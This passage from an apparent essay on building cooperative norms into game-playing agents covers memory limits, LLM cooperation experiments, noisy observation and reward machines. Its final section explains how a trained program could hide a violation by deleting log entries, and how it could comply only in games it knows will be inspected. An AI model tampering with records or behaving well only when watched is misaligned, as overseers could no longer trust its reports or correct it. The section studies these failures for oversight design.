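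Persona prompts are harder to interpret. When a fictional villain's name changes a model's choices, the model may have no stable preference, or it may have one and be playing a character who doesn't share it. The difference matters little to anyone dealing with the model, since its moves are the same either way.

The most direct evidence would come from inside the model. Singh compared the internal activity of trained and untrained versions of the 27B model and extracted a single direction in which they differed. Adding it to the untrained model's activity reproduced most of the resistance to personas, but little of the resistance to fictional characters. Researchers could try the same kind of intervention on the norm. They would look for an internal record of whether the opponent cooperated last round, alter it while leaving the text of the game unchanged, and see whether the model's willingness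 to defect changes. Grace holds that a preference requires something in the agent that its behaviour has to match. On that view, a positive result would be stronger evidence than any number of cooperative moves.

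## What happens when the relevant history is long?

The norms that researchers have so far trained into language models refer to one previous move, which is easy to store. A norm that refers to the whole history could be much harder to store, because *n* rounds have 4ⁿ possible histories, or about a million for ten rounds and 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ for a hundred.

Suppose Anna's utility were a table that gave every history its own number, independent of all the others. A computer writing a billion entries a second would need about 5 × 10⁴³ years to fill in the table for a hundred rounds. Learning the table becomes hopeless for much shorter games, because Anna couldn't infer any entry from the others. At one entry a minute, she would need two years to learn the table for a ten-round game and about two thousand years for a fifteen-round game.

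She can therefore only use a utility that lets her work out the value of a history from a few facts about it. A norm penalty allows this, because she can keep running totals of her points and violations. But to know whether her next move is a violation, she has to remember something about the past.

### How much memory a norm needs

In the 1950s, John Myhill and Anil Nerode showed how to work out how much memory a machine needs to recognise a pattern, and their method also works for norms. Two pasts are equivalent if every possible continuation adds the same number of violations to both. Anna can forget the difference between equivalent pasts, since it will never affect how she should judge a move. If two pasts are not equivalent, some continuation breaks the norm more often after one than after the other, and she will misjudge it if her memory is in the same state after both. Her memory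 therefore needs one state for each group of equivalent pasts. Two groups take one bit of memory, and four take two.

If the norm is to copy Ben's last move, the histories fall into two groups, one for each move he might have made. Anna needs one bit of memory, which she overwrites after every round.

"Do not defect first" also divides histories into two groups, but they are very unequal, since only one of the million or so possible ten-round histories contains no defection. One bit of memory is again enough to tell the groups apart, as in the two-state reward machine.

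No finite reward machine can implement the norm "never defect more often than Ben has". Suppose Anna breaks it whenever she defects without Ben having defected more often than she has in earlier rounds. If Ben is ahead by three defections in one history and by five in another, and Anna then defects four times while he cooperates, her fourth defection breaks the norm in the first history but not in the second. The same argument separates any two different leads, so each lead forms its own group of histories. In an endless game Ben's lead can grow without limit, so there are infinitely many groups.

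Tracking the lead takes little memory, even over a long history. After a hundred rounds the lead has at most 201 possible values, which fit into eight bits, and after a million rounds it still fits into 21 bits.

Some norms are just as short to state but need far more memory. Suppose that in the second half of a hundred-round game, Anna has to repeat Ben's moves from the first half in the same order. Each possible sequence of his fifty moves requires different behaviour from her later, so after round fifty she needs fifty bits of memory, enough to distinguish about 10¹⁵ sequences. A more realistic case is someone who owes favours to some of her many acquaintances and has to remember which ones.

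### A window of recent rounds

A player may have only a window showing the last *w* rounds instead of a stored record. The window works just as well for copying Ben's last move.

No fixed window of recent rounds is long enough to apply the norm "do not defect first". Suppose a player sees only the last eighty rounds. In one history, both players have cooperated for 81 rounds. In another, her opponent defected in round one and both have cooperated since. She sees the same eighty rounds of mutual cooperation in both cases, but defecting now would break the norm only in the first. Those eighty rounds take 160 bits to record, but they don't include the one bit she needs, which is whether anyone has already defected.

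She can still obey the norm. If she defects only when she can see an earlier defection by Ben, she will never defect first, because the window can't show a defection that didn't happen. She only loses the permission to retaliate for defections older than the window. In effect, she follows the more forgiving rule under which the permission to retaliate runs out after *k* rounds, where *k* is the length of the window. A trainer who calculates her penalties from the same window has a worse problem, since he will sometimes subtract 4 points for a defection that the original norm allows.

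A player can also use her own moves as a record. To play grim trigger, Anna only has to see the last round. She cooperates if both players cooperated in it and defects otherwise. After the first defection by either player, she defects in every round, because the last round always includes her own defection. This record stops working if the players ever go back to cooperating.

### What longer memory gains a player

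A player with a longer memory doesn't necessarily earn more points. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Nowak and Hilbe, 2024) explains a result that William Press and Freeman Dyson proved in 2012 for endless games in which players maximise their average points per round. If Ben looks back *n* rounds, Anna has a best reply that requires her to look back no further. Whatever Ben ignores cannot affect what he does next, so Anna gains nothing by considering it.

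Press and Dyson also found that a player who remembers one round can force a fixed relation between the two players' long-run payoffs, which *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* describes as a way to extort opponents. Suppose Anna cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after only Ben defects, 7/26 after only she defects, and 0 after mutual defection. Her average payoff then exceeds 1 point per round by three times as much as Ben's does, however much Ben remembers. He does best by always cooperating, which earns him about 1.9 points a round and her about 3.7.

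The result about best replies need not hold for a player whose utility depends on the past. Suppose Ben tosses a coin in every round, so his strategy uses no memory. A selfish Anna always defects, which takes no memory either. Now suppose she subtracts 4 points from her utility for defecting first, and the game continues with probability 0.9 after each round. She loses 1.5 points a round on average by cooperating, but she can expect to wait fewer than two rounds for Ben to defect, so she expects to lose less than 3 points by waiting. She therefore does best by cooperating until his first defection and defecting from then on, which requires her to remember whether he has defected.

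Longer memory may also help a population cooperate. Glynatsi and her co-authors studied strategies that respond to the other player's last *n* moves, in a game where cooperating lowers a player's own payoff but raises the other player's by more. They call a strategy a partner if it never defects first and no opponent can do better against it than by always cooperating. In their model, never defecting first means cooperating whenever the other player has cooperated in each of the last *n* rounds, which is the forgiving rule again, with *k* equal to *n*.

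Suppose the cost is 1, the benefit is 3 and Anna remembers Ben's last two moves. If he alternates between cooperating and defecting, he loses 1 every two rounds and gains 3 each time she cooperates. If he always cooperated, he would get 4 every two rounds. To keep alternating from earning him more than that, she can cooperate at most five times out of six, on average, when she remembers one defection. When she remembers two, the limit is two times out of three. Partners can thus be quite generous, as long as they cooperate less often with each additional defection they remember.

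In simulations in which strategies spread by imitation, players cooperated more when they could remember two or three moves instead of one, but only if their strategies could respond to the order of the moves. Longer memory made almost no difference when strategies could use only the number of times the other player had cooperated. If the same holds for norms, a count of defections alone may be a poor basis for one.

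The drawback is that the number of possible strategies grows very quickly. Among strategies that never randomise and depend only on both players' past moves, 16 use the last round, 65,536 use the last two, and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ use the last three. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* reports a search of the three-round strategies that required a supercomputer. It found that a tiny fraction are "friendly rivals", which cooperate with copies of themselves but never let an opponent finish ahead in the long run.

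Sun, Su and Wang (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions*, develop a framework for strategies of any memory length, with players who imitate successful neighbours on a network. They calculate how large the benefit of cooperation must be, relative to its cost, for cooperation to become common. On a network where this ratio must exceed 10 if neighbours play only one round, endless play without mistakes lowers the threshold. Their formula gives 3.4 for players who respond to the other's last move, and about 1.9 for players who respond to both players' last moves. It falls further as memory gets longer. These figures assume that higher payoffs make a player only slightly more likely to be imitated. The advantage of a long memory also depends on a high chance of further rounds, because a short game doesn't provide enough history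 to use.

Sun and colleagues present their result as a challenge to the view that longer memory brings no advantage, but the result is compatible with Press and Dyson's proof. Press and Dyson hold Ben's strategy fixed. In a population, the strategies people use also affect which strategies others copy, so a strategy can promote cooperation without beating anyone.

*Evolutionary dynamics under coordinated reciprocity* (2025) proposes a strategy called CORE as a less complex way to use more of the past than a longer memory window. It reports that CORE promotes cooperation better than limited-memory strategies do.

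Whatever norm they hold, people also need memory to learn which strategies work well and to choose between them. Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe (2023), in *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory*, simulated players who imitate others with higher payoffs. When the benefit of cooperation was ten times its cost, players who compared long-run averages cooperated 98 per cent of the time, and those who compared only their latest payoffs did so 51 per cent. Gaps like this mostly closed when players remembered two or three recent payoffs.

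### "The Memory Curse"

A language model that plays from a transcript of recent rounds can base its moves only on those rounds. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how transcript length affects cooperation across seven models and four games. Two or three copies of a model played each other for up to 500 rounds, with a 99 per cent chance of continuing after each round. The models saw the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds, and the researchers ran each combination three times. The prompt told the models to reason briefly before moving and to maximise their long-run total payoff.

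The games included the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game for three players. In the trust game, one player could gain a great deal by exploiting the other. In the traveller's dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 5, where 5 is the cooperative choice. Both receive the lower number, but if the numbers differ, the player who named the lower one gains another 2 and the other loses 2.

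In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, the models cooperated less as the window grew from two rounds to eighty. In the other ten, cooperation stayed above 90 per cent. The table gives some of the cooperation rates.

| Model and game | 2 rounds visible | 10 rounds visible | 80 rounds visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 92.1% | 23.4% | 20.6% |
| Mistral-7B, prisoner's dilemma | 96.9% | 95.5% | 85.3% |
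| The other five models, prisoner's dilemma | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 92.7% | 57.6% | 7.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, trust game | 50.8% | 32.8% | 6.9% |
| Mistral-7B, trust game | 37.8% | 39.3% | 34.8% |

The count of 18 makes the effect look more uniform than it is. It includes Mistral-7B in the trust game, where cooperation fell by only 3 percentage points. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation collapsed only for GPT-OSS-20B. Still, several of the falls are far too large to be chance, and they contradict the usual expectation that players who remember more will cooperate more easily.

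Liu and colleagues suggest that one defection leads to retaliation, and that both then stay in a long transcript for many rounds. If a model sees only the last two rounds, a defection drops out of its input two rounds later, so the model acts forgivingly whether or not it is disposed to forgive.

To test whether the transcript's contents mattered or only its length, the researchers kept it at eighty rounds in the trust game but replaced the oldest 78 with invented records of mutual cooperation. Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation rate rose from 7 to 97 per cent and Gemma-3-12B's from 10 to 84. GPT-OSS-20B's rose less, from 3 to 36 per cent. Length alone can't explain the collapse. All five models in this test also cooperated more than they had when shown only the last two rounds, so the invented records gave them a reason to trust each other as well as hiding old defections. In the traveller's dilemma,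 GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 42 per cent of the time with purely cooperative invented records, but only 3 per cent with ones that mixed cooperation and defection.

Liu and colleagues also paired a copy that saw two rounds with one that saw eighty. In the trust game, the copy with the longer window cooperated less in all five models tested, by 10 to 28 percentage points. That copy was always the second player, and the payoffs differ between the two roles, so the role may explain part of the gap. In the public goods game, which doesn't have this problem, a GPT-OSS-20B copy with a short window cooperated 38 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for its two partners with long windows.

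The researchers then counted words in the models' written reasoning. As the window grew, words about risk and betrayal stayed about as frequent, but words about trust and mutual benefit became less common, falling by 57 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B. They conclude that the models give less thought to future cooperation rather than becoming more suspicious. The word counts are weak evidence for this by themselves, since a model stuck in mutual defection has less cooperation to write about.

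Liu and colleagues ran a better test by changing how a model reasons. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 1,751 pieces of reasoning from the public goods game, chosen because they looked ahead to future rounds. With eighty rounds visible, its cooperation rate rose from 50 to almost 100 per cent in that game, from 35 to 100 in the trust game, from 17 to 96 in the traveller's dilemma and from 85 to 100 in the prisoner's dilemma. But 98 per cent of the pieces that looked ahead in this way ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to think about the future or simply to cooperate. Games between copies of the same model can't distinguish these explanations, and playing the model against a partner that defects on purpose would test them better.

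In the last experiment, the models gave only their moves, without written reasoning. This often prevented the collapse. Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100 per cent of the time in the trust game with eighty rounds visible, compared with 7 per cent when it reasoned first. But GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation rate still fell from 97 to 25 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma. Reasoning evidently helped Gemma-3-12B in the public goods game with eighty rounds visible, where it cooperated 53 per cent of the time with reasoning and never without it.

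These results test how well the models use history to maximise their own payoff, as the prompt told them to, and not whether they hold a norm. With a 99 per cent chance of another round, two selfish players in this prisoner's dilemma could keep cooperating with a one-round window, so GPT-OSS-20B played badly by the standard of its instructions. All seven are open models below the frontier, and stronger models may cope better with long transcripts.

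The results bear on which norm to train. Once a model had defected, a norm against defecting first would not have ended the hundreds of rounds of defection that followed, but a time limit on retaliation would have given the models a reason to stop.

Liu and colleagues propose that agents should summarise their history or selectively forget parts of it. If an agent follows a norm, its summary must distinguish between pasts that the norm treats differently. For the norm "do not defect first", a single line stating whether anyone has defected could replace the whole transcript, although the agent might need more to predict its partner.

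### Histories without an end

If the game never ends, there is no complete history to judge at any time. This makes compliance with "do not defect first" harder to establish than a breach. Anyone who has watched every round so far can identify a breach when it happens. But as long as neither player has defected, Anna could still be the first to do so, however long she has cooperated. Her compliance is settled only if Ben defects first while she cooperates, because she can then no longer break the norm. Compliance with "never defect more often than Ben has" is never settled, because however often Ben has defected, she could later defect more often.

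Computer scientists call a requirement of this kind a safety property, meaning that every breach can be detected after finitely many steps. Some norms are not safety properties. If Anna must always return to cooperation eventually, then even a thousand rounds of mutual defection do not break the norm, because she might still cooperate later. A trainer could never identify a round in which she deserved a penalty. He would have to set a deadline, such as ten rounds, which would turn the norm into a safety property.

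Endless histories also make it harder to weigh a norm against points. If Anna cooperates for ever, her points add up to infinity, and subtracting a penalty of 4 changes nothing. If she maximises her average per round, as the players in Press and Dyson's theory do, a single penalty has no effect on the average. She can be the first to defect only once, so no finite penalty for it would affect her choices. A penalty for defecting on someone who cooperated in the previous round could still affect them, because she could incur it repeatedly.

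Discounting keeps the total finite. Suppose Anna multiplies everything by 0.9 for each round that passes. In round 50, a gain of 2 points and a penalty of 4 have shrunk by the same factor, so she still prefers to cooperate in that round. Seen from round one, however, the penalty for breaking the norm in round 50 is only about 0.02 points. That is reasonable if 0.9 is the chance of another round, because she will probably never reach round 50. It is harder to defend if 0.9 represents impatience, because defecting first is just as wrong later in the game. If she discounts her points but not the penalty, the norm becomes stricter as the game goes on, and by round 50 defecting first would have to gain her about 700 points to be worthwhile.

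## What happens when part of the history is unobserved or misperceived?

So far we have assumed that whatever Anna remembers is accurate, even if she remembers little. In practice she may press the wrong key, misread Ben's move or never see it. Her record of the history then differs from the actual history, and we have to decide which one her utility depends on.

### The history and the record of it

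Suppose Anna and Ben play two rounds, and Anna cooperates in the first. Ben defects in that round with probability 5 per cent, and Anna's screen shows his move wrongly 5 per cent of the time. She learns her points only at the end, so the screen is her only evidence of what he did. If it shows a defection, either Ben defected and the screen is right, which has probability 0.05 × 0.95, or he cooperated and the screen is wrong, which has probability 0.95 × 0.05. These are equally likely, so the chance that he defected is 1/2.

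Ben is sure to cooperate in round two, so Anna gains 2 points by defecting. She incurs the norm penalty of 4 only if the history is clean, which has probability one half, so her expected penalty is also 2. She is therefore indifferent between defecting and cooperating, each of which is worth 3 to her.

In general, she should retaliate only if the chance that Ben really defected is above 1 − 2/λ. The stronger the norm, the better the evidence she needs, and under an absolute ban she needs certainty, which a screen that makes mistakes can never provide. A defection on the screen is also less likely to be real when Ben is more trustworthy. If he defects only 1 per cent of the time, the probability that it is real is 16 per cent, and the expected penalty for retaliating rises to about 3.4.

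Now suppose Anna can check a log that is always right. She is equally likely to find that Ben defected, in which case she gets 5 points by retaliating, or that he cooperated, in which case she gets 3 by cooperating. Looking raises her expected utility for the round from 3 to 4, so she would sacrifice up to 1 point to look.

Her incentives reverse if the penalty depends on what her record shows at the end of the game. The record now shows that Ben defected, so she can retaliate and get 5 points without a penalty. Checking the log would correct the record half the time and lower her expected utility to 4, so she would give up as much as 1 point to avoid looking. If the screen had shown cooperation, she would give up as much as 2 points to have the entry changed.

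These two Annas would behave identically if the screen were perfect and nobody could tamper with it, so an experimenter who wants to tell them apart should offer them the log or a chance to edit the record. People ordinarily understand the norm to be about the true history, which Anna can't change by deleting the evidence or forgetting what she did. But a utility over the record is much easier to build, because a program can only calculate with the data it has.

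### How one mistake starts a feud

A player can make the wrong move by accident or misread the other player's move. Either mistake is enough to ruin cooperation between two tit-for-tat players.

Suppose each move goes wrong with the same small probability. An error during mutual cooperation starts a feud in which the players take turns defecting. The next error ends the feud and is equally likely to lead to mutual cooperation or mutual defection. Mutual defection lasts until another error restarts the feud. In the long run the players spend a quarter of their time in each of the four outcomes and average (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points a round instead of 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that two players who moved at random would do just as well.

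A lower error rate makes each phase last longer but doesn't raise this average. If 1 per cent of moves go wrong, an error happens about once in fifty rounds, so most ten-round games contain none and the damage appears mainly in long games.

### Repairs to tit-for-tat, and the norms they amount to

Game theorists have proposed several strategies that recover from mistakes. The table shows what happens after a single error when both players use the same strategy, and how we could restate each strategy as a norm for Anna.

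| Strategy | After a slip | After a misreading | As a norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Feud | Feud | Copy Ben's last move |
| Generous tit-for-tat | Short feud | Short feud | The same, but forgive one defection in three |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | One retaliation, then cooperation | Feud | Defect only if Ben is in the wrong and you are not |
| Win-stay lose-shift | One round of mutual defection, then cooperation | The same | Cooperate if your last moves matched, otherwise defect |
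| Prudent Pavlov | Two rounds of mutual defection, then cooperation | The same | After moves that differ, defect until two rounds of mutual defection have passed |

Generous tit-for-tat always returns cooperation but retaliates against only some defections. The best amount of generosity depends on the payoffs. If Ben defects once on a generous Anna and then cooperates, he gains 2 points, then loses 3 if she retaliates. To keep him from gaining on average, she must retaliate at least two times in three, so she can forgive at most one time in three. (The Stanford Encyclopedia gives 25 per cent for these payoffs, but the formula it quotes from Molander gives 1/3.) If both players forgive at that rate, they retaliate twice on average after a slip before one of them forgives.

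This strategy is awkward to write as a utility, because no single retaliation shows that Anna retaliates too often. She also has no reason to randomise in exactly the right proportion. One solution is to include die rolls in the history. Anna rolls a die after each of Ben's defections, and the norm forbids her to retaliate if she rolls a 1 or 2.

Contrite tit-for-tat, which the economist Robert Sugden proposed in 1986, keeps track of who is in the wrong. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997) give the rules in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*. A player who cooperates is in good standing. A player who defects stays in good standing if she was already in good standing and the other player was not, and is in bad standing otherwise. A player using the strategy cooperates unless she is in good standing and the other player isn't.

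If Ben defects by mistake, he falls into bad standing. In the next round he cooperates while Anna retaliates, and since he provoked her, she stays in good standing. Both then return to cooperation, and each has lost 1 point because of the mistake. This rule is almost the same as the earlier remedy for feuds, in which only a violation of the norm justifies retaliation. It requires two bits of memory, one for each player's standing. A window of recent moves cannot replace them, however long it is, because once two players have been taking turns defecting for longer than the window, it no longer shows who started.

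Contrition fails when the players disagree about what happened. Suppose Ben cooperates but Anna sees a defection. She retaliates, which she believes the norm allows. Ben sees an unprovoked defection and retaliates. Anna believes he deserved her retaliation and had no right to answer it, so she defects again. Each follows the norm according to their own record of the game, and they average 2.5 points a round.

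Win-stay lose-shift, also called Pavlov, avoids this by cooperating if both players made the same move in the last round and defecting otherwise, regardless of who defected. If Anna misreads Ben's cooperation as defection, she defects in the next round while he cooperates. Both see that these moves differ, so both defect once, and then both cooperate because their moves matched. Pavlov is a strange moral rule, since it requires someone who has just exploited a cooperator to defect again. It also does badly against a player who always defects, because it cooperates with him every second round.

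With our payoffs, win-stay lose-shift is also slightly too forgiving. A player who defects against it gets 5 and then 1, the same total as two rounds of cooperation, so defecting is better if there is any chance that the game will end in between. At *p* = 0.9, defecting yields an expected 5.9, compared with 5.7 for cooperating. Boerlijst and colleagues therefore suggest Prudent Pavlov, which adds a second round of mutual defection. With our payoffs, their stability condition requires *p* to be above about 0.62.

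The studies disagree about which repair is best. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found generous tit-for-tat highly effective against players who had not adapted to noise and contrite tit-for-tat better against those who had. They judged Pavlov "not robust". Boerlijst and colleagues simulated evolving strategies in populations that began with constant defection. The populations ended up with contrite tit-for-tat or something close to it in 79 of 100 runs when the payoff for exploiting a cooperator was 5.5, and in 71 of 100 when it was 3.5. But these simulations included only slips, not misreadings, which contrition can't handle.

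People seem to allow for noise without an elaborate rule. In the noisy experiment by Dreber and colleagues, the computer reversed one move in eight, and players could not tell when it had reversed the other player's move. If a partner meant to defect one time in eight, half of the defections the player saw would have been slips, as in Anna's example. Players who were more inclined to attribute unprovoked defections to error cooperated more. When cooperation paid well, players commonly waited for several defections before punishing, and those who did earned high payoffs.

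### When each player sees something different

If Anna and Ben watch the same faulty scoreboard, they may both be wrong about the past, but they share a record on which they can base a norm. Under private monitoring, each sees a separate signal of the other's move and doesn't know what the other saw. Suppose both cooperate for ten rounds and each signal has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong. If they take their signals at face value, there is a 48 per cent chance that exactly one of them believes the other has defected. The norm permits retaliation according to that player's record, but the retaliation would be the first defection in the other's.

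Selfish players have an additional problem. Suppose they plan to cooperate and to punish any defection they see. If Anna is sure that Ben is following the plan, she must conclude that any defection she sees is an error. Ben doesn't know what she saw, so punishing him would provoke needless retaliation, and she ignores the apparent defection. But if she ignores defections, Ben can gain by defecting.

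In 2002, Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki found a way around this problem for a repeated prisoner's dilemma with private signals that are nearly always right. Each player randomises so that the other does equally well by cooperating or defecting, whatever has happened so far. Neither then has to guess what the other saw.

The "equalizer" strategies of Boerlijst and colleagues show how such indifference is possible in the simpler case where both players see every move. Suppose Anna cooperates with probability 0.8 after mutual cooperation, 0 after Ben exploits her, 1 after she exploits him and 0.6 after mutual defection. If Ben always cooperates, Anna cooperates in five rounds out of six, and he averages 3 × 5/6 = 2.5. If he always defects, she cooperates in three rounds out of eight, and he averages 5 × 3/8 + 1 × 5/8 = 2.5. Every other strategy also earns him an average of 2.5 in the long run.

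Takuo Sugaya later extended the folk theorem to private monitoring in a much wider class of games, including games with quite inaccurate signals, if the players are patient enough. These results are of limited use to someone building an agent, because they show that cooperative equilibria exist but don't show that two strangers would find the same one. The players also have to know how often signals are wrong, and an indifferent player has no reason to keep to the strategy. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, complain more generally that game theorists have mostly proved that equilibria exist instead of constructing simple strategies that work in many complicated settings.

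Such equilibria also fit badly with a norm such as "do not defect first". Under the equalizer strategy, Anna defects a fifth of the time after mutual cooperation, which the norm forbids while the history contains no defection. If Ben has a norm penalty too, he is no longer indifferent between cooperating and defecting first.

### Judging a partner by one's own results

Peysakhovich and Lerer propose an agent that ignores its partner's moves and looks only at its own rewards. It cooperates while its average reward is above a threshold and defects otherwise. The threshold lies between what the agent would average with a cooperator and what it would average if it always cooperated with a defector.

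With our payoffs these averages are 3 and 0, so a fairly strict threshold might be 2.7. Suppose Anna uses it and Ben cooperates for ten rounds, then defects twice. After his first defection her average is still 2.73, so she cooperates. After the second it is 2.5, so she defects. If Ben now cooperates, she gets 5 points in each of the next two rounds. Her average rises to 2.86, and she cooperates again. Ben has earned 10 points in these four rounds, instead of the 12 he would have earned if both had kept cooperating. Peysakhovich and Lerer compare such compensation to giving flowers as an apology.

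They prove that, in the long run, the agent cooperates fully with a cooperator, and a partner who keeps the agent's average below the threshold earns no more than he would from mutual defection. The proof assumes that any pair of strategies leads to a definite long-run average that doesn't depend on how the game started.

After 1,000 rounds of mutual cooperation, Ben would have to defect 112 times in a row to bring Anna's average payoff below 2.7. Judging an old partner by an average over the whole past is therefore far too lenient. A shorter window would correct this but cause more false alarms.

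Peysakhovich and Lerer tested the idea in a game called Fishery, in which two agents fish from opposite sides of a lake and cannot see each other. A young fish is worth 1 point. If an agent leaves it alone, it swims across, matures and is worth 3 points to the other agent. They trained 50 pairs of selfish agents and 50 pairs of cooperative agents, as they did for the switching program described earlier, and estimated the thresholds from simulated games. The resulting agents kept cooperating with cooperators and soon stopped defectors from fully exploiting them, even though they never saw what their partner did.

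Judging a partner only by rewards fails when harm is rare but large. In a version of the video game Pong, a player who scores gains 1 point and the other player loses 2. In a riskier version, the other player instead loses 2/*p* points with probability *p*, which is the same loss on average. If *p* is 10 per cent, an agent could concede ten goals and still have a 35 per cent chance of having lost nothing. When the risky games were short, defectors exploited the agents that looked only at rewards. Lerer and Peysakhovich's earlier agents, which calculate the expected effect of each move, did not have this weakness, but they have to see the moves.

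An agent of this kind follows a different norm from "do not defect first". It may retaliate against a cooperative partner after a run of bad luck, or miss a defection after good luck. The difference is smaller in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, because a cooperator who receives 0 knows that the other player defected.

### When others' rewards are hidden

Many social preferences depend on how well other people are doing, which is also hard to observe. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, trained agents that see one another's situations and moves but not one another's rewards. Each agent learns to predict its own reward, then estimates the others' rewards by predicting what it would have received in their place. It uses these estimates in a standard social preference, such as wanting the others to do well or disliking unequal results.

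In Clean Up, one of three games, five agents can eat apples or do the unrewarded work of cleaning a river so that more apples grow. Agents without social preferences collected 248 apples in total. Agents that disliked inequality and used estimated rewards collected 1,353, and the poorest of them got about 250. Agents that also disliked inequality but saw the true rewards collected 964, and the poorest got 96. In Commons Harvest, another of the games, agents must leave some apples uneaten so that more will grow. There, access to the true rewards led to larger harvests, though most of the extra apples went to a single agent.

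The part of the study closest to a preference over histories is a "standing ledger". Each agent keeps a running average of what it thinks every agent has earned over many episodes, and gives less weight to its own gains if it has been ahead. Mohamed and colleagues tested this in Escape Room, where three of five agents must each pay 1 point to pull a lever that opens a door, so the other two can leave and collect 10 each. Without the ledger, the same agents paid every time. With the inequality-averse version of it, even the worst-off agent gained 1.27 points per episode on average. But the group earned only about 13 of a possible 17 points, because the agents didn't coordinate on whose turn it was to pay. Exactly three pulled the lever at the first step only 18 per cent of the time, as often as if they had chosen independently.

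Giving the agents a single shared ledger of the true rewards, instead of private ledgers that disagreed, hardly changed the result. This suggests that disagreement between the ledgers was not the main reason the agents failed to coordinate, although the check used only three training runs per setting. With an accurate shared record, the agents can see who has made sacrifices in the past, but they still need a convention for who makes the next one. In Clean Up, none of the 24 ledger settings the researchers tried did well enough in preliminary runs to justify a full test.

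When Mohamed and colleagues restricted each agent's view to part of the map, the agents trained to avoid inequality stopped collecting apples in Clean Up. Their estimates of past rewards were still accurate, but they failed because of an added term that predicted how well another agent was about to do from the small area around it. Adding the same term to agents that saw the true rewards also destroyed their cooperation. Agents trained to help the others do well, which used the estimates only to weight their learning updates, still collected about 1,280 apples.

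This work leaves open what happens when agents miss or misperceive part of the history, because its agents always see each other's moves during training. The ledger also can't show who defected first, because it records only amounts.

### Reward machines with uncertain inputs

The reward machine for "do not defect first" can never return from "defected" to "clean", so a single wrong input can affect the rewards in every later round. Suppose both players always cooperate and the machine misreads Ben's move 5 per cent of the time. After 14 rounds it is more likely than not to have moved to "defected" by mistake, and from then on it would give Anna the full 5 points for defecting against Ben, who has always cooperated. A machine for count (b), which uses only the previous round, can also be wrong, but each error lasts only one round.

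A more careful design replaces the state with the probability *c* that the history is still clean. When Anna defects on a cooperator, the machine gives her a reward of 5 − 4*c*, the average of the two possible rewards weighted by their probabilities. If Ben defects 5 per cent of the time, each signal of cooperation multiplies *c* by about 0.997 and each signal of defection halves it. After ten signals of cooperation *c* is about 0.97, and one signal of defection then lowers it to about 0.49. The machine now has more than two states because *c* can take many values, and Anna has to see *c* to know what reward to expect.

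The calculation is reliable only if its assumptions about the errors are correct. Suppose the program reads the same faulty signal twice and treats the readings as independent. Its estimate of the chance that Ben defected in that round jumps from 50 to 95 per cent, although the second reading adds no information. The expected penalty for retaliating falls from 2 points to 0.2, and Anna retaliates confidently on evidence that should have left her undecided. Cameras and logs often repeat the same error, so a designer has to model how errors in successive rounds are correlated.

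### A trainer who sees part of the history

However a trainer words a norm, he calculates rewards from his own record of what happened, so the program he trains may learn to look compliant in that record instead of complying.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) models this problem with an agent that installs software while a person sees only the log. The agent can discard its error messages, so a log without errors may mean that nothing went wrong or that the agent hid a failure. In the model, the person assigns a probability to each explanation, and these probabilities can differ between an empty log and one that begins with a successful step.

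The same idea applies to Anna's norm. Suppose a program plays the last round with a clean history and can delete the entry for that round. If the trainer thinks that a missing entry hides a first defection with probability *b*, he subtracts 4*b* points. Defecting gains the program 2 points, so it comes out ahead by defecting and deleting the entry whenever *b* is below 1/2. A more suspicious trainer removes this incentive, but he also penalises programs whose entries are missing because of a technical fault. Those programs then have a reason to divert effort from the task to proving their innocence.

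*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes modelling the evaluator's beliefs and using them to interpret his feedback. If we know that he takes a missing entry as a sign of good behaviour, we can discount his approval. This requires an accurate model of his beliefs, which is hard to check.

Random inspection is a simpler remedy. Suppose the trainer can inspect only one game in four. If he subtracts 4 points for each violation he finds, the expected penalty is 1 point, and the program does better by defecting first in the last round. Subtracting 16 points restores the expected penalty to 4, as the norm requires. But the program must not be able to tell which games he will inspect. If it can, it will cooperate in those games and defect in the others, and the trainer will find no violations.
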